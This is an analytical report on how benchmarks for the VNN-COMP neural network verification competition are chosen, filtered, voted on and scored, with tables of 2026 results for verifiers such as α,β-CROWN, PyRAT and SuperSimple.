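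Arbitrary numbers are the most common compromise and the easiest to correct. The kinds of requirement come from the application, but the rings in LSNC-ReLU and many of the test points in the Collins benchmark were chosen at random, and the thresholds in ml4acopf were set partly by using an attack. Proposers could instead ask a grid operator how large a violation is acceptable without changing the form of the verification problem. But this might make some instances too easy or too hard for a competition, which is presumably why proposers tune these numbers themselves.

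## Choosing networks and instances

Besides a property, a benchmark's proposer has to choose which networks to verify and at which inputs. These choices can limit what the benchmark measures as much as the property does. In monotonic_acasxu, for example, every property was false, so the benchmark could only measure how well verifiers search for counterexamples.

### Size and difficulty

The networks in the 2026 competition range from about 100 parameters, in the smallest SAT ReLU network (each of these encodes a logic formula), to 138 million in VGG16, a classifier for ImageNet photographs. These results from Ladner and colleagues show how little size reveals about difficulty:

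| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| ViT | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 70 |
| cora | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 152 | 150 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 15 |

PyRAT solved 83% of the VGG16 instances and 10% of the LSNC-ReLU instances, although VGG16 has about 500,000 times as many parameters.

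One reason is the effective input dimension, the number of inputs the specification allows to vary. The TLL networks have only two inputs, so a verifier can split the input square into small pieces. Their parameter counts are also inflated, because the proposer stacked several parallel computations into one fully connected network in which many weights are zero. Some VGG16 specifications let only a single pixel change and others let the whole picture change, so verifying VGG16 can mean very different things.

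The parameter count is not a good measure of the number of ReLUs. A fully connected layer from 784 inputs to 250 ReLUs has 196,250 parameters. A convolutional layer with 16 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, applied to a CIFAR-10 image, has 448 parameters and 16,384 ReLUs because it reuses the same weights at every position in the image.

The number of ReLUs matters less than how many are unstable, or able to be either active or inactive within the input region. Suppose a first-layer unit's input is 1 at the test image, and the absolute values of its weights add up to 50. Changing every pixel by up to ε can change the unit's input by up to 50ε. At a radius of 2/255, the input stays above 0.6, so the unit is always active. At 8/255, it can fall to −0.57, and the verifier may have to split on the unit. If training had kept that sum down to 20, the unit would still always be active at 8/255.

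The training method can matter more than the architecture. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, 2025) describes a method that reduces the number of unstable units. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the resulting networks stayed verifiable as the radius grew, while networks from competing methods did not.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, recorded the size of α,β-CROWN's branch-and-bound tree, measured in subproblems, on five networks. The tree size was 2,535 for one MNIST network but only 366 to 896 for three CIFAR-10 networks, which have four times as many inputs. The CIFAR-10 network labelled "deep" had the smallest tree of the three. Networks therefore can't be ranked by difficulty on size alone, although these figures don't separate the effects of architecture, training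 and radius.

### Small transformers and a small detector

The α,β-CROWN team proposed the ViT benchmark to encourage work on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, and its attention step compares every patch with every other. Attention is much harder to bound than a ReLU layer because it multiplies numbers that all depend on the input and then applies softmax.

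The proposers used two or three layers with three attention heads each to make verification feasible. The smallest model in the original vision-transformer design has 12 layers, 12 heads and 86 million parameters. One of the benchmark's networks splits a CIFAR-10 image into four patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 16 pairs of patches to compare. The other splits it into 16 patches of 8 by 8 pixels, which gives 256 pairs.

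They also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation computed from the current input, so a verifier has to bound a division and a square root. Batch normalisation uses constants fixed after training and is linear. The resulting networks classify 60% and 62% of unaltered images correctly. The specifications use a radius of 1/255, which is half the smaller of the customary radii.

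The same team simplified YOLOv2, an object detector, which has to locate objects as well as name them. They replaced its main image-processing network with a much smaller one that takes pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. The detector divides the picture into a grid of 13 by 13 cells and predicts five boxes per cell, or 845 boxes in all. (The competition's statistics give this benchmark 1 to 308 inputs, apparently copied from NN4Sys. A colour picture of this size has 8,112.)

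The property requires at least one box to predict the same object with enough confidence under any small change to the picture. The published description includes no requirement for where that box has to be. If the specification files don't constrain its position either, a detector could satisfy the property while placing a pedestrian's box on the other side of the road.

α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 YOLO properties. Such results are good evidence that a verifier can handle attention or a detector's many outputs. They are weak evidence that it could verify a full-sized model, because the proposers removed some of the difficult operations as well as most of the parameters.

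### Filtering the test points

Many images in a random test sample are of little use for comparing verifiers. The network misclassifies some, PGD quickly finds adversarial examples for others, and simple bounds are enough to verify many of the rest. Proposers often remove these images, which makes better use of the six hours the competition allows per benchmark but means that the scores no longer describe performance on a random sample.

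Suppose a network misclassifies 300 of 1,000 test images. PGD finds counterexamples for another 200, quick bounds prove 400 robust, and the remaining 100 become the benchmark. If one verifier proves 60 of these and another proves 50, they score 60% and 50%. If both can also prove the 400 easy cases, they certify 46% and 45% of the full test set. Filtering makes the difference between the verifiers easier to detect, but the filtered scores greatly overstate the network's certified accuracy.

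The ViT benchmark excludes every image for which PGD found a counterexample in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps. Nearly all the remaining properties are probably true, so a tool gains little by searching well for counterexamples and risks little by claiming too many proofs. ACT, a 2026 entrant, reported all 200 properties as proved and received the full score, well ahead of α,β-CROWN's 123. ACT's answers may be right, but always answering "unsat" would also have earned full marks, as on NN4Sys. On dist_shift, which contains eight false properties, ACT lost points on seven of them.

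The proposers warn that the filtered benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. *SoundnessBench* (2024) argues more broadly that nobody knows the right answer to most hard instances, so it is difficult to check the result when only one tool claims a proof.

For cifar100, the same team removed the images that CROWN, a fast form of bound propagation, could prove by itself. This worked as intended, since SuperSimple, which relies on CROWN and an optimised version of it, proved none of the 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. But the filter removes only what CROWN can prove. A verifier that works differently might easily prove some of the remaining instances and fail on some of the removed ones, and the benchmark would not include those failures.

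The cifar100 proposers kept some violated properties, which they estimated at around 18% of the instances, to catch tools that "prove" false properties. In 2026, the verifiers found counterexamples for 33 of the 200 instances (16.5%). SuperSimple found all 33 with PGD, so these instances can expose false proofs but don't test whether a verifier can find counterexamples that PGD misses.

Without any filter, the mix can be even more lopsided. The traffic-sign benchmark has 45 instances, from three networks with three images each and five radii. No verifier proved any of them. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck found 22 of these and PyRAT found one. The networks round intermediate values to +1 or −1, a step whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so an ordinary gradient search has no direction to follow. The benchmark is therefore a fairly good test of counterexample search on such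 networks, but it cannot currently compare how well verifiers prove properties.

### Challenging Certified Training

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University built a benchmark in 2026 by measuring difficulty directly. He took six image classifiers produced by certified training, which includes computed bounds in the training objective. He ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, or 60,000 queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. The last column below adds the timeouts to the proofs, which gives the highest certified accuracy a perfect verifier could reach.

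| Images and radius | Network | Correct when unaltered | Proved robust | Timeouts | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
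| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The networks trained for the larger CIFAR-10 radius caused far fewer timeouts, even though their input boxes were wider. Training for that radius seems to have made them easier to bound but much less accurate.

At 2/255 the standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the ranges overlap, so the wide network may be more robust, and its apparent disadvantage could come entirely from the verifier. This uncertainty is one practical reason to want better verifiers. Another is the time spent on timeouts, since the 2,994 unfinished queries alone ran for about 830 hours.

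Kaulen grouped each network's queries by running time and drew ten instances: two that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that timed out. The six networks gave 60 instances in total. Timeouts make up 30% of the benchmark but only 5% of the original queries, so a verifier's score does not measure its success rate on the original queries.

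| Verifier | Proved | Counterexample found | Solved, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 38 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 11 |

No verifier solved 21 of the instances, so the benchmark leaves room for progress and also separates the current tools.

This method is circular because a tool that competes on the benchmark also graded the difficulty. Whether that helps or hurts α,β-CROWN depends on the mix of solved instances and timeouts. Suppose two verifiers each solve 80% of a large pool, their successes are unrelated, and the first grades the pool. The first will score 100% on a benchmark of instances it solved and zero on a benchmark of its timeouts, while the second will score 80% on either. With Kaulen's mix of 42 solved instances and 18 timeouts, the first would score 70% and the second 80%, although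 they are equally good. Real verifiers tend to struggle with the same instances, which reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it.

A timeout can also depend more on a tool's settings than on the problem. The running times in the 2026 results suggest that each network's instances are listed from easiest to hardest, with the three timeouts last. If so, Vibecheck found counterexamples for three of the 18 timeouts, each in less than nine seconds. SuperSimple found two of them with PGD, and α,β-CROWN, which had run in its standard configuration during the grading, found the same two in the competition. The other 15 remained undecided, as did six instances that α,β-CROWN had settled during the grading, when it had more time. The competition's time limit averaged 360 seconds.

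Grading with several verifiers would make the result less dependent on one tool. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) object more generally that benchmarks report little about difficulty except running time. They propose a "Difficulty Profile" of several measurable quantities, intended to show whether loose bounds or something else is slowing a verifier down.

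### What a simple baseline can solve

Kaulen also wrote SuperSimple, the competition's deliberately basic entry. It never splits a problem into cases, and it ran without a graphics processor. It is meant partly to identify saturated benchmarks, which have become so easy that they no longer distinguish good verifiers from each other.

SuperSimple solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, or 46%. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164, or 94%. More than half of SuperSimple's total came from safeNLP, by far the largest benchmark. Without safeNLP, SuperSimple's share falls to 32% and the winner's only to 91%. Kaulen and colleagues list no comparable entry for 2025, so we can't identify a trend yet.

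SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs, a difference the overall figures don't show.

| Benchmark | Instances | Proofs: SuperSimple | Proofs: α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples: SuperSimple | Counterexamples: α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| malbeware (malicious software) | 150 | 120 | 121 | 29 | 29 |
| cora | 180 | 21 | 25 | 126 | 127 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 161 | 418 | 662 | 662 |
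| ACAS Xu | 186 | 54 | 139 | 38 | 47 |
| cifar100 | 200 | 0 | 127 | 33 | 33 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 0 | 27 | 11 | 11 |

By this standard, malbeware is saturated. SuperSimple solved 149 of the benchmark's 150 instances, so branch and bound and other later techniques can barely improve a verifier's score.

The cora benchmark is a less obvious case. SuperSimple solved 147 instances and the best tools solved 152, but no tool solved 28 of the instances in the time allowed. The benchmark's proposers wanted to encourage fast verification, so they set short time limits, 30 seconds on average, and included networks trained in three different ways. Most of the properties were false, and PGD refuted nearly all of those. Longer time limits might make the benchmark useful again without changing the networks.

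ACAS Xu is saturated only for the leading verifiers, and the developer of a new one can still learn something from it.

*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced NeuralSAT, argues that easy benchmarks also encourage developers to add fast paths, such as an attack or a single pass of bound propagation, that settle a problem before the main algorithm starts. SuperSimple consists only of such fast paths. They are worth having, but a benchmark they can solve barely tests the main algorithm.

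### Generating networks systematically

In *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification*, Xu, Shriver and colleagues (2020) wanted problems that cover the range of possible difficulties, rather than problems based on whatever networks were available. Their generator, GDVB, starts with one network and property and varies features such as the number of layers and units per layer. LESS Lab counts nine factors that affect how verifiers perform on its project page for GDVB.

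Trying every combination would take too long. With three settings for each of nine factors, there would be 3⁹ = 19,683 problems. GDVB therefore borrows an idea from software testing called combinatorial interaction testing, whose simplest form requires only that every pair of settings occur together somewhere. Here is an example with three factors:

| Problem | Depth | Width | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
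| 1 | shallow | narrow | small |
| 2 | shallow | wide | large |
| 3 | deep | narrow | large |
| 4 | deep | wide | small |

If depth, width and radius each have two settings, there are eight possible combinations, but four can be chosen that include every pairing of depth with width, depth with radius, and width with radius. For nine factors with three settings each, fewer than 20 problems are enough to cover all the pairs. Unlike a collection of similar networks, a benchmark built this way can show, for example, that a verifier handles deep networks but not wide ones.

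Developers have since used GDVB to make harder tests for their own tools. The NeuralSAT paper includes 60 generated CIFAR-10 problems. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), which introduced a verifier called VeriStable, combined 38 generated networks with 16 properties to get 608 problems. The developers then ran the verifiers α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB on each problem for 200 seconds and reduced the set to 90.

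Systematic generation produced a varied pool, but a filter based on two existing verifiers discarded 85% of it. Such a filter can undo the generator's even coverage. If it keeps the problems that those verifiers fail to finish, it also gives a new tool an advantage over them in comparisons. It would help if authors also published results for the full pool.

Another drawback of changing the architecture is that the new network needs new weights. Two networks of different depths will also differ in accuracy, in the number of unstable units, and perhaps in whether the property is true. If the deeper network takes longer to verify, the reason may therefore have little to do with its depth.

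### Making an equivalent network harder

Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, say that many existing benchmarks have become trivial while the harder ones often remain unsolvable. Their tool, ReLUSplitter, makes an instance harder to verify without retraining the network. It rewrites the network to turn stable ReLUs into unstable ones while computing exactly the same function.

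A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose a ReLU's input z always lies between 2 and 6, so the unit is active and simply returns z. Any number t equals ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), so the unit can be rewritten as

ReLU(z) = ReLU(ReLU(z − 4) − ReLU(4 − z) + 4).

The two sides are equal for every z, but z − 4 and 4 − z both range from −2 to 2, so both new inner units are unstable. Before the change, a verifier could represent the output exactly as z. Afterwards, if it bounds the first inner unit from above by the usual straight line and the second from below by zero, it can only prove that the output is at most z/2 + 3. At z = 2, this bound is 4, although the true output is 2. The verifier can recover the lost precision by splitting at z = 4, but a network with many such units may need many splits.

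The competition version takes its original instances from four earlier benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, and gives the rewritten instances three times the time limit. It has 20 specifications, 104 networks and 120 instances, which is consistent with 20 original instances and five rewritten versions of each.

| Verifier | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck (each) | 96 | 24 |
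| ACT | 90 | 18 |
| NeuralSAT | 84 | 24 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 24 |
| Bright | 58 | 24 |
| NNV | 51 | 6 |
| SuperSimple | 28 | 24 |
| n2v | 9 | 24 |

The verifiers differ clearly in proving properties but hardly at all in finding counterexamples. This is expected because the PGD search for counterexamples depends only on the function the network computes, and rewriting doesn't change it. Anyone using ReLUSplitter to make a benchmark harder should therefore start from true properties.

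The method cannot change the right answer, so a proof or valid counterexample for the original network also holds for every rewritten version. Troxell and colleagues point out two limitations: the answer still has to come from the original benchmark, and only one source of difficulty varies. The rewritten networks are also artificial. In the example above, a developer could program a verifier to detect pairs of units with opposite inputs and merge them back, which would improve its score without helping on any network produced by training. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck already solve all 120 instances, so the next version will need more splitting or harder original networks.

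## How the competition has chosen its benchmarks

ThanhVu Nguyen, one of the two creators of ReLUSplitter, also develops NeuralSAT, a verifier that competes on it. Such double roles are normal at VNN-COMP, where verifier developers propose many of the benchmarks and, since 2024, have also voted on which ones count towards the main ranking.

### From a friendly test to a vote

The first edition, in 2020, had five benchmarks, eight teams and no winner. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a stepping stone towards a common set of problems and mentions no formal rule for proposing or admitting benchmarks. The teams ran their tools on their own machines, which had from 4 to 40 processors, so nobody could fairly compare the running times.

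In 2021 each team could propose one benchmark. The organisers required networks in ONNX and specifications in VNN-LIB, and ran all the tools themselves on rented Amazon servers of equal cost. They capped the sum of each benchmark's time limits at six hours. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) reports that the participants agreed on the benchmarks at an online meeting on 1 June, a few weeks before they submitted their tools. There were nine benchmarks, including one from 2020 that the organisers ran but did not score.

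The 2022 rules let each team submit or endorse up to two benchmarks, so a company without a verifier could now propose a problem if a team endorsed it. Proposers also had to make it possible to generate new random instances, so that teams could not tune their tools to particular queries. The 2021 rules had only encouraged this. Teams submitted tools and benchmarks through a website that installed and tested them automatically, which allowed the organisers to run more benchmarks. Brix and colleagues count 12 benchmarks for 2022, although the categories they list add up to 11.

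The 2023 edition kept the common formats and equal-cost hardware. Participants chose their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test instances, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*. Eight of the benchmarks used in 2026 have "2023" in their names.

The 2024 edition introduced two scored tracks and a vote to divide the benchmarks between them. The rule in Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, has stayed the same since:

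- A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it.
- It enters the extended track if it gets at least one vote but falls short of half.
- The organisers do not score a benchmark that gets no votes.

The regular track determines the main ranking. The threshold in the table assumes one vote per team.

| Year | Teams | Votes needed for the regular track | Regular benchmarks | Extended benchmarks |
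|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 2025 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 9 |
| 2026 | 11 | 6 | 24 | 6 |

(One of the 2025 teams withdrew during the evaluation. The eleven teams of 2026 entered 13 tools, so the threshold that year would be seven if every tool had a vote. The winner's extended-track total in 2024 was 900 points, which would take nine benchmarks at the maximum of 100 each, not eight.)

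In 2026, all the regular benchmarks had specifications in VNN-LIB 2.0 for the first time. The organisers also tightened their checks on counterexamples and published their evaluation software so that teams could test their tools on their own servers. Ladner and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of that year's tracks. Their overview of network types repeats the tracks from 2025 and leaves out the five new benchmarks, so the counts above follow their benchmark statistics, which match the results.

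### What the vote decides

In all three years, every benchmark received at least one vote, so voting has determined each benchmark's track but has never excluded one from the competition. The published rules do not prohibit a team from voting for its own benchmark. If this is allowed, any team that enters a tool can guarantee its proposal a place in the extended track. Proposers who do not enter a tool cannot vote, so they need to persuade one team to vote for their benchmark, much as they needed an endorsement in 2022.

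Benchmarks can also move from the extended track to the regular track. Seven of the nine extended benchmarks from 2025, including ViT, VGG16 and ReLUSplitter, were in the regular track a year later. Four of the six in the 2026 extended track were new and available only in VNN-LIB 2.0, which fewer tools could read. The extended track therefore serves partly to hold benchmarks until most verifiers can handle them.

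Teams do not seem to vote only for benchmarks on which their own tools do well. In 2026, the traffic-sign benchmark reached the regular track although only three of the 13 tools solved any of its instances, and VGG16 reached it although only four did. Some teams may have overestimated their tools when they voted, but at least a few must have supported benchmarks on which they then scored fewer points than their rivals.

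A more serious limitation is that only developers of verifiers vote, not the people who would use the proofs. Developers can judge whether a problem is technically interesting and whether their tools can read the files, but not necessarily whether a grid operator or an aircraft manufacturer would care about the answer.

### A census of the 2026 benchmarks

How far has the competition moved beyond norm balls? The table below sorts the 30 benchmarks of 2026 by their main property. Each goes into the first class that fits, in this order:

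1. Synthetic test: someone constructed the networks or properties mainly to test verifiers.
2. Application requirement: the property concerns what a particular system should do, or supports a proof about that system.
3. Global or relational: the property covers the whole input space or compares several outputs.
4. Semantic: the inputs represent a meaningful change, such as camera motion or rephrasing.
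5. Norm ball: the inputs are small numerical changes to a data point.

| Class | Benchmarks | Number | Instances | Share of instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm ball | Challenging Certified Training, cifar100, cora, malbeware, tinyimagenet, traffic signs, VGG16, ViT, YOLO | 9 | 1,125 | 31% |
| Semantic | cGAN, dist_shift, MetaRoom, safeNLP | 4 | 1,273 | 35% |
| Application requirement | ACAS Xu, adaptive cruise control, cersyve, Collins RUL, LinearizeNN, LSNC-ReLU, ml4acopf, NN4Sys | 8 | 713 | 20% |
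| Global or relational | isomorphic_acasxu, monotonic_acasxu | 2 | 100 | 3% |
| Synthetic test | ReLUSplitter, SAT ReLU, SoundnessBench, TLL Verify Bench | 4 | 312 | 9% |
| Unclear | CCTSDB-YOLO, Collins Aerospace, Smart Turn | 3 | 95 | 3% |

Norm balls are the largest class by number of benchmarks, but semantic properties have the most instances. They lead only because of safeNLP, whose 1,080 small text queries make up 30% of the competition's instances. Without safeNLP, norm balls would account for 44% of the instances and semantic properties for 8%. The count by benchmark matters more for the ranking because every benchmark has equal weight.

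Several of these placements are doubtful:

- Ladner and colleagues had no descriptions of seven benchmarks. Three of the seven are in the "unclear" row. The names of adaptive cruise control and the two relational ACAS Xu benchmarks suggest their classes. Malbeware is a classifier of malicious software with about 4,000 varying inputs, which suggests norm balls but does not prove it.
- cersyve's certificates have to hold over a whole state space, so the benchmark could also count as global.
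- NN4Sys and Collins RUL mix several kinds of property. NN4Sys includes monotonicity, which is relational, and some of the Collins properties are close to norm balls.
- ReLUSplitter takes its properties from older benchmarks, most of them for image classifiers. Only its networks are artificial.
- TLL Verify Bench asks about the whole input square, but both its networks and its thresholds are random.

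Norm balls make up roughly a third of the instances under any reasonable sorting of the benchmarks. Their share would fall to 27% if malbeware were moved out of the norm-ball class, and rise to 37% if ReLUSplitter and the three unclear benchmarks were moved into it.

The benchmarks in the early editions were much more uniform. Brix and colleagues sort them by network type and dataset, so the comparison below assumes that every benchmark based on MNIST or CIFAR-10 used norm balls.

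| Class | 2020 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm ball | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Application requirement | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| All others | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Total | 5 | 9 | 30 |

ACAS Xu was the only exception in 2020, and the first version of NN4Sys, a database-indexing benchmark, joined it in 2021. On this count, the number of norm balls rose slightly, but their share fell from about 80% to 30% because nearly all the growth came from other kinds of property.

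The common format excluded some of this variety. DNNF, a tool that searched for counterexamples in the 2021 competition, already accepted conditions that compared outputs with inputs, but the competition's version of VNN-LIB could not express them. The only two benchmarks in the "global or relational" class arrived with VNN-LIB 2.0 in 2026. Researchers had been interested in such properties for years, so their absence from earlier editions is only weak evidence of a lack of interest.

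### Benchmarks from the people who compete

Ladner and colleagues name the proposers of 22 of the 30 benchmarks. Teams that entered a verifier in 2026 proposed 13 of the 22, and seven of these 13 use norm balls. Of the nine benchmarks from other proposers, only the traffic-sign benchmark from the West University of Timișoara uses them. The other eight include benchmarks on power grids, aircraft maintenance, camera motion and chatbots. Opening the competition to people without a verifier seems to have made its benchmarks much more varied.

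Outsiders and insiders overlap. Edoardo Manino entered no tool in 2026 but proposed SAT ReLU and co-wrote that year's report. Changliu Liu, who co-proposed cersyve, helped write the reports on the first editions. Six of the nine authors of the 2026 report belong to teams that competed that year. Entrants have also long contributed to the reports. According to the acknowledgements of *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), the tools' authors helped prepare and review that report.

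The developers of α,β-CROWN, which won in 2026 as it had in 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025, proposed more benchmarks than anyone else: cifar100, LSNC-ReLU, NN4Sys (with researchers at Northeastern University), SoundnessBench, tinyimagenet, ViT and YOLO. All seven were in the regular track in 2026, where they made up 29% of the benchmarks and 30% of the instances. If this gave α,β-CROWN an advantage, it should do better against its rivals on these seven than on the other 17. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points and the others get proportionally fewer, which gives these averages:

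| Verifier | Average on the seven | Average on the other 17 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Vibecheck | 92.3 | 96.0 |
| PyRAT | 54.4 | 84.3 |
| NeuralSAT | 50.4 | 80.7 |

α,β-CROWN got full marks on all 17 of the other benchmarks and lost points only on its developers' own, mostly because ACT claimed more proofs on ViT and because α,β-CROWN gave a wrong answer on SoundnessBench. Vibecheck slightly outscored it on the seven. Against PyRAT and NeuralSAT, however, α,β-CROWN had a much larger lead there than elsewhere. This may be a home advantage, or it may reflect the difficulty of the seven, which include a transformer benchmark and two with large residual networks. The first four places would be the same without them.

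Other proposers show no obvious home advantage. CORA came eighth on its own team's cora benchmark. NeuralSAT tied for third on ReLUSplitter.

In both 2024 and 2025, the voters left three of the leading team's benchmarks in the extended track rather than the regular one: ViT, YOLO and a benchmark on the stability of a quadrotor. The team's benchmarks made up a quarter of the regular track in both years, with three out of 12 in 2024 and four out of 16 in 2025.

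A team that proposes a benchmark has some advantages that can't be seen in the scores. It is unlikely to propose a problem that its own tool cannot load, and it knows about the problem before anyone else does. It also influences what its rivals work on, since they have to support the new network type or give up the points. Brix and colleagues count this influence on research among the competition's goals, and it can be useful, as when the ViT benchmark gave every team a reason to support attention. But it can also narrow the range of research if most proposals come from people who use similar methods.

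The need for votes also gives proposers a reason to simplify. Between 2024 and 2025, for example, the proposers of the quadrotor benchmark replaced the drone's real equations of motion with a learned ReLU network. The simplified version still spent 2025 in the extended track before moving up. The change may have had nothing to do with votes, but a benchmark that needs support from six teams will do better if six tools can handle its operations.

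### Old benchmarks return

All 20 benchmarks scored in 2024 returned in 2025 and 2026, though the quadrotor benchmark's equations had changed. All 25 from 2025 also returned in 2026, some in revised versions. The five new benchmarks that year had 260 instances in total, 7% of all instances. The competition dropped benchmarks more often in its earlier editions. For example, an image-segmentation network used in 2022 was gone by 2024.

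Keeping old benchmarks lets developers of a new verifier practise on them before their first competition, and repeated results could show how fast the field is improving.

Reusing benchmarks also makes it easier to tune tools to them. Several of the most successful verifiers combine many strategies and settings, and the 2021 and 2022 rules explicitly let teams choose these separately for each benchmark. Randomly generated instances limit how closely a tool can fit particular queries, but the networks stay the same, and the 186 ACAS Xu queries are the same every year. A tool may therefore solve more of an old benchmark because its developers have learned the benchmark's quirks, without becoming better on new problems.

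Brix and colleagues foresaw this difficulty. They rejected scoring all previous benchmarks every year because it would burden participants too much. Instead, they suggested keeping one challenging and representative benchmark from each edition, with tighter limits on tuning. As an example of what can go wrong, they cited cifar2020, the unscored benchmark kept from the first edition. By 2022 it had so few unsolved instances that it could barely be used to measure further progress.

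Since 2024 the competition has come close to the policy they rejected. The 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues and the 2026 report still list benchmarks for tracking progress as a future idea. The organisers could get most of the benefit by keeping a few old benchmarks unchanged for this purpose and retiring benchmarks that a basic tool can solve. The vote is poorly suited to retiring benchmarks, because a single vote is enough to keep one in the competition.

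### The six-hour budget

A proposer can divide the six-hour cap into six queries of an hour each, 216 queries of 100 seconds, or 1,080 queries of 20 seconds, as in safeNLP. Many short queries usually make a better comparison, since one lucky answer matters less among 200 than among six. In 2026, about 77% of the instances belonged to benchmarks with an average time limit below two minutes.

Cost is a good reason for the organisers to limit the time. The limits in the 2026 benchmarks add up to 147.5 hours. If each of 13 tools used all of that time, a single run of the competition would cost nearly 6,000 dollars at the 2022 price of about three dollars an hour. Most queries finish early, so a run should cost less, but teams also need test runs. Ladner and colleagues mention the expense as a reason for publishing the evaluation software. The cap does not seem to be strict, because their statistics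 list 15 hours for LinearizeNN and 11.5 for ml4acopf.

Short time limits favour verifiers that start quickly and settle most queries with a few fast steps. They reveal little about a verifier that needs an hour for a hard proof, although an engineer with one network to certify might be willing to let it run for a week. The proposers of the cora benchmark chose short limits deliberately, arguing that waiting several days for a single answer is often hard to justify. Both views are reasonable for different users, but the competition mostly serves users who need answers quickly.

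Collins Aerospace is the only benchmark whose time limits average an hour, but it does not test whether verifiers can prove a property in that time. All six of its instances are false, and four verifiers found every counterexample. Among benchmarks with any true properties, VGG16 has the longest average limit, 20 minutes, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its true properties. The existing rules would allow a benchmark of six hard properties that are probably true, with an hour for each.

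## How scores and rankings are computed

A benchmark adds at most 100 points to a verifier's total, however many instances it has. Under the rules that Ladner and colleagues give for 2026, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Give the tool 10 points for each correct answer, whether it is a proof or a counterexample, and take away 150 for each wrong one. A timeout, a crash or an "unknown" counts as zero.
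2. Divide the tool's points on the benchmark by the highest number that any tool got there, and multiply by 100.
3. Add up these scores over all the benchmarks in the track.

On ACAS Xu, the best tools solved all 186 instances and so had 1,860 points. The verifier nnenum gave 139 proofs, 44 counterexamples and one wrong answer:

183 × 10 − 150 = 1,680 points, and 1,680 / 1,860 × 100 = 90.3.

The verifier came eighth on the benchmark, but it would have scored 98.4 and tied for fifth if it had returned "unknown" instead of the wrong answer.

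### What a wrong answer costs

One wrong answer cancels the points from 15 correct ones, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is more than 15/16 (about 94%) likely to be right.

A mistake matters more on a smaller benchmark. On safeNLP, which has 1,080 instances, one mistake removes about 1.4 of the 100 points. On cersyve, which has 12, one mistake outweighs the other 11 answers even if they are all correct, because they earn 110 points and the penalty is 150. nnenum found three of cersyve's counterexamples and made one mistake, so it scored −120 points.

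A negative total on a benchmark counts as zero, although this floor isn't in the written rules. A tool that can't solve any instance of a benchmark therefore loses no points by guessing, however bad the odds, and a tool whose mistakes have already cancelled its points can make more without lowering its score. Agate, an early prototype with a last-minute bug in its counterexamples, had −97,530 points on safeNLP. The results list this score as 0, so it didn't reduce Agate's points from other benchmarks.

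NeuralSAT gave 963 correct and 86 wrong answers on safeNLP. Just 65 wrong answers would have been enough to reduce its score on that benchmark to zero. If it had answered "unknown" in those 86 cases, it would have scored 89.2 on safeNLP and 1,814.7 overall. That total would have put it third, just ahead of PyRAT's 1,813.6, instead of fourth.

### Equal weight for unequal benchmarks

The best tools on each benchmark solved every instance, so each of cersyve's 12 instances is worth about 8.3 points and each of safeNLP's 1,080 instances is worth about 0.09. Solving one cersyve instance therefore counts as much as solving 90 safeNLP instances.

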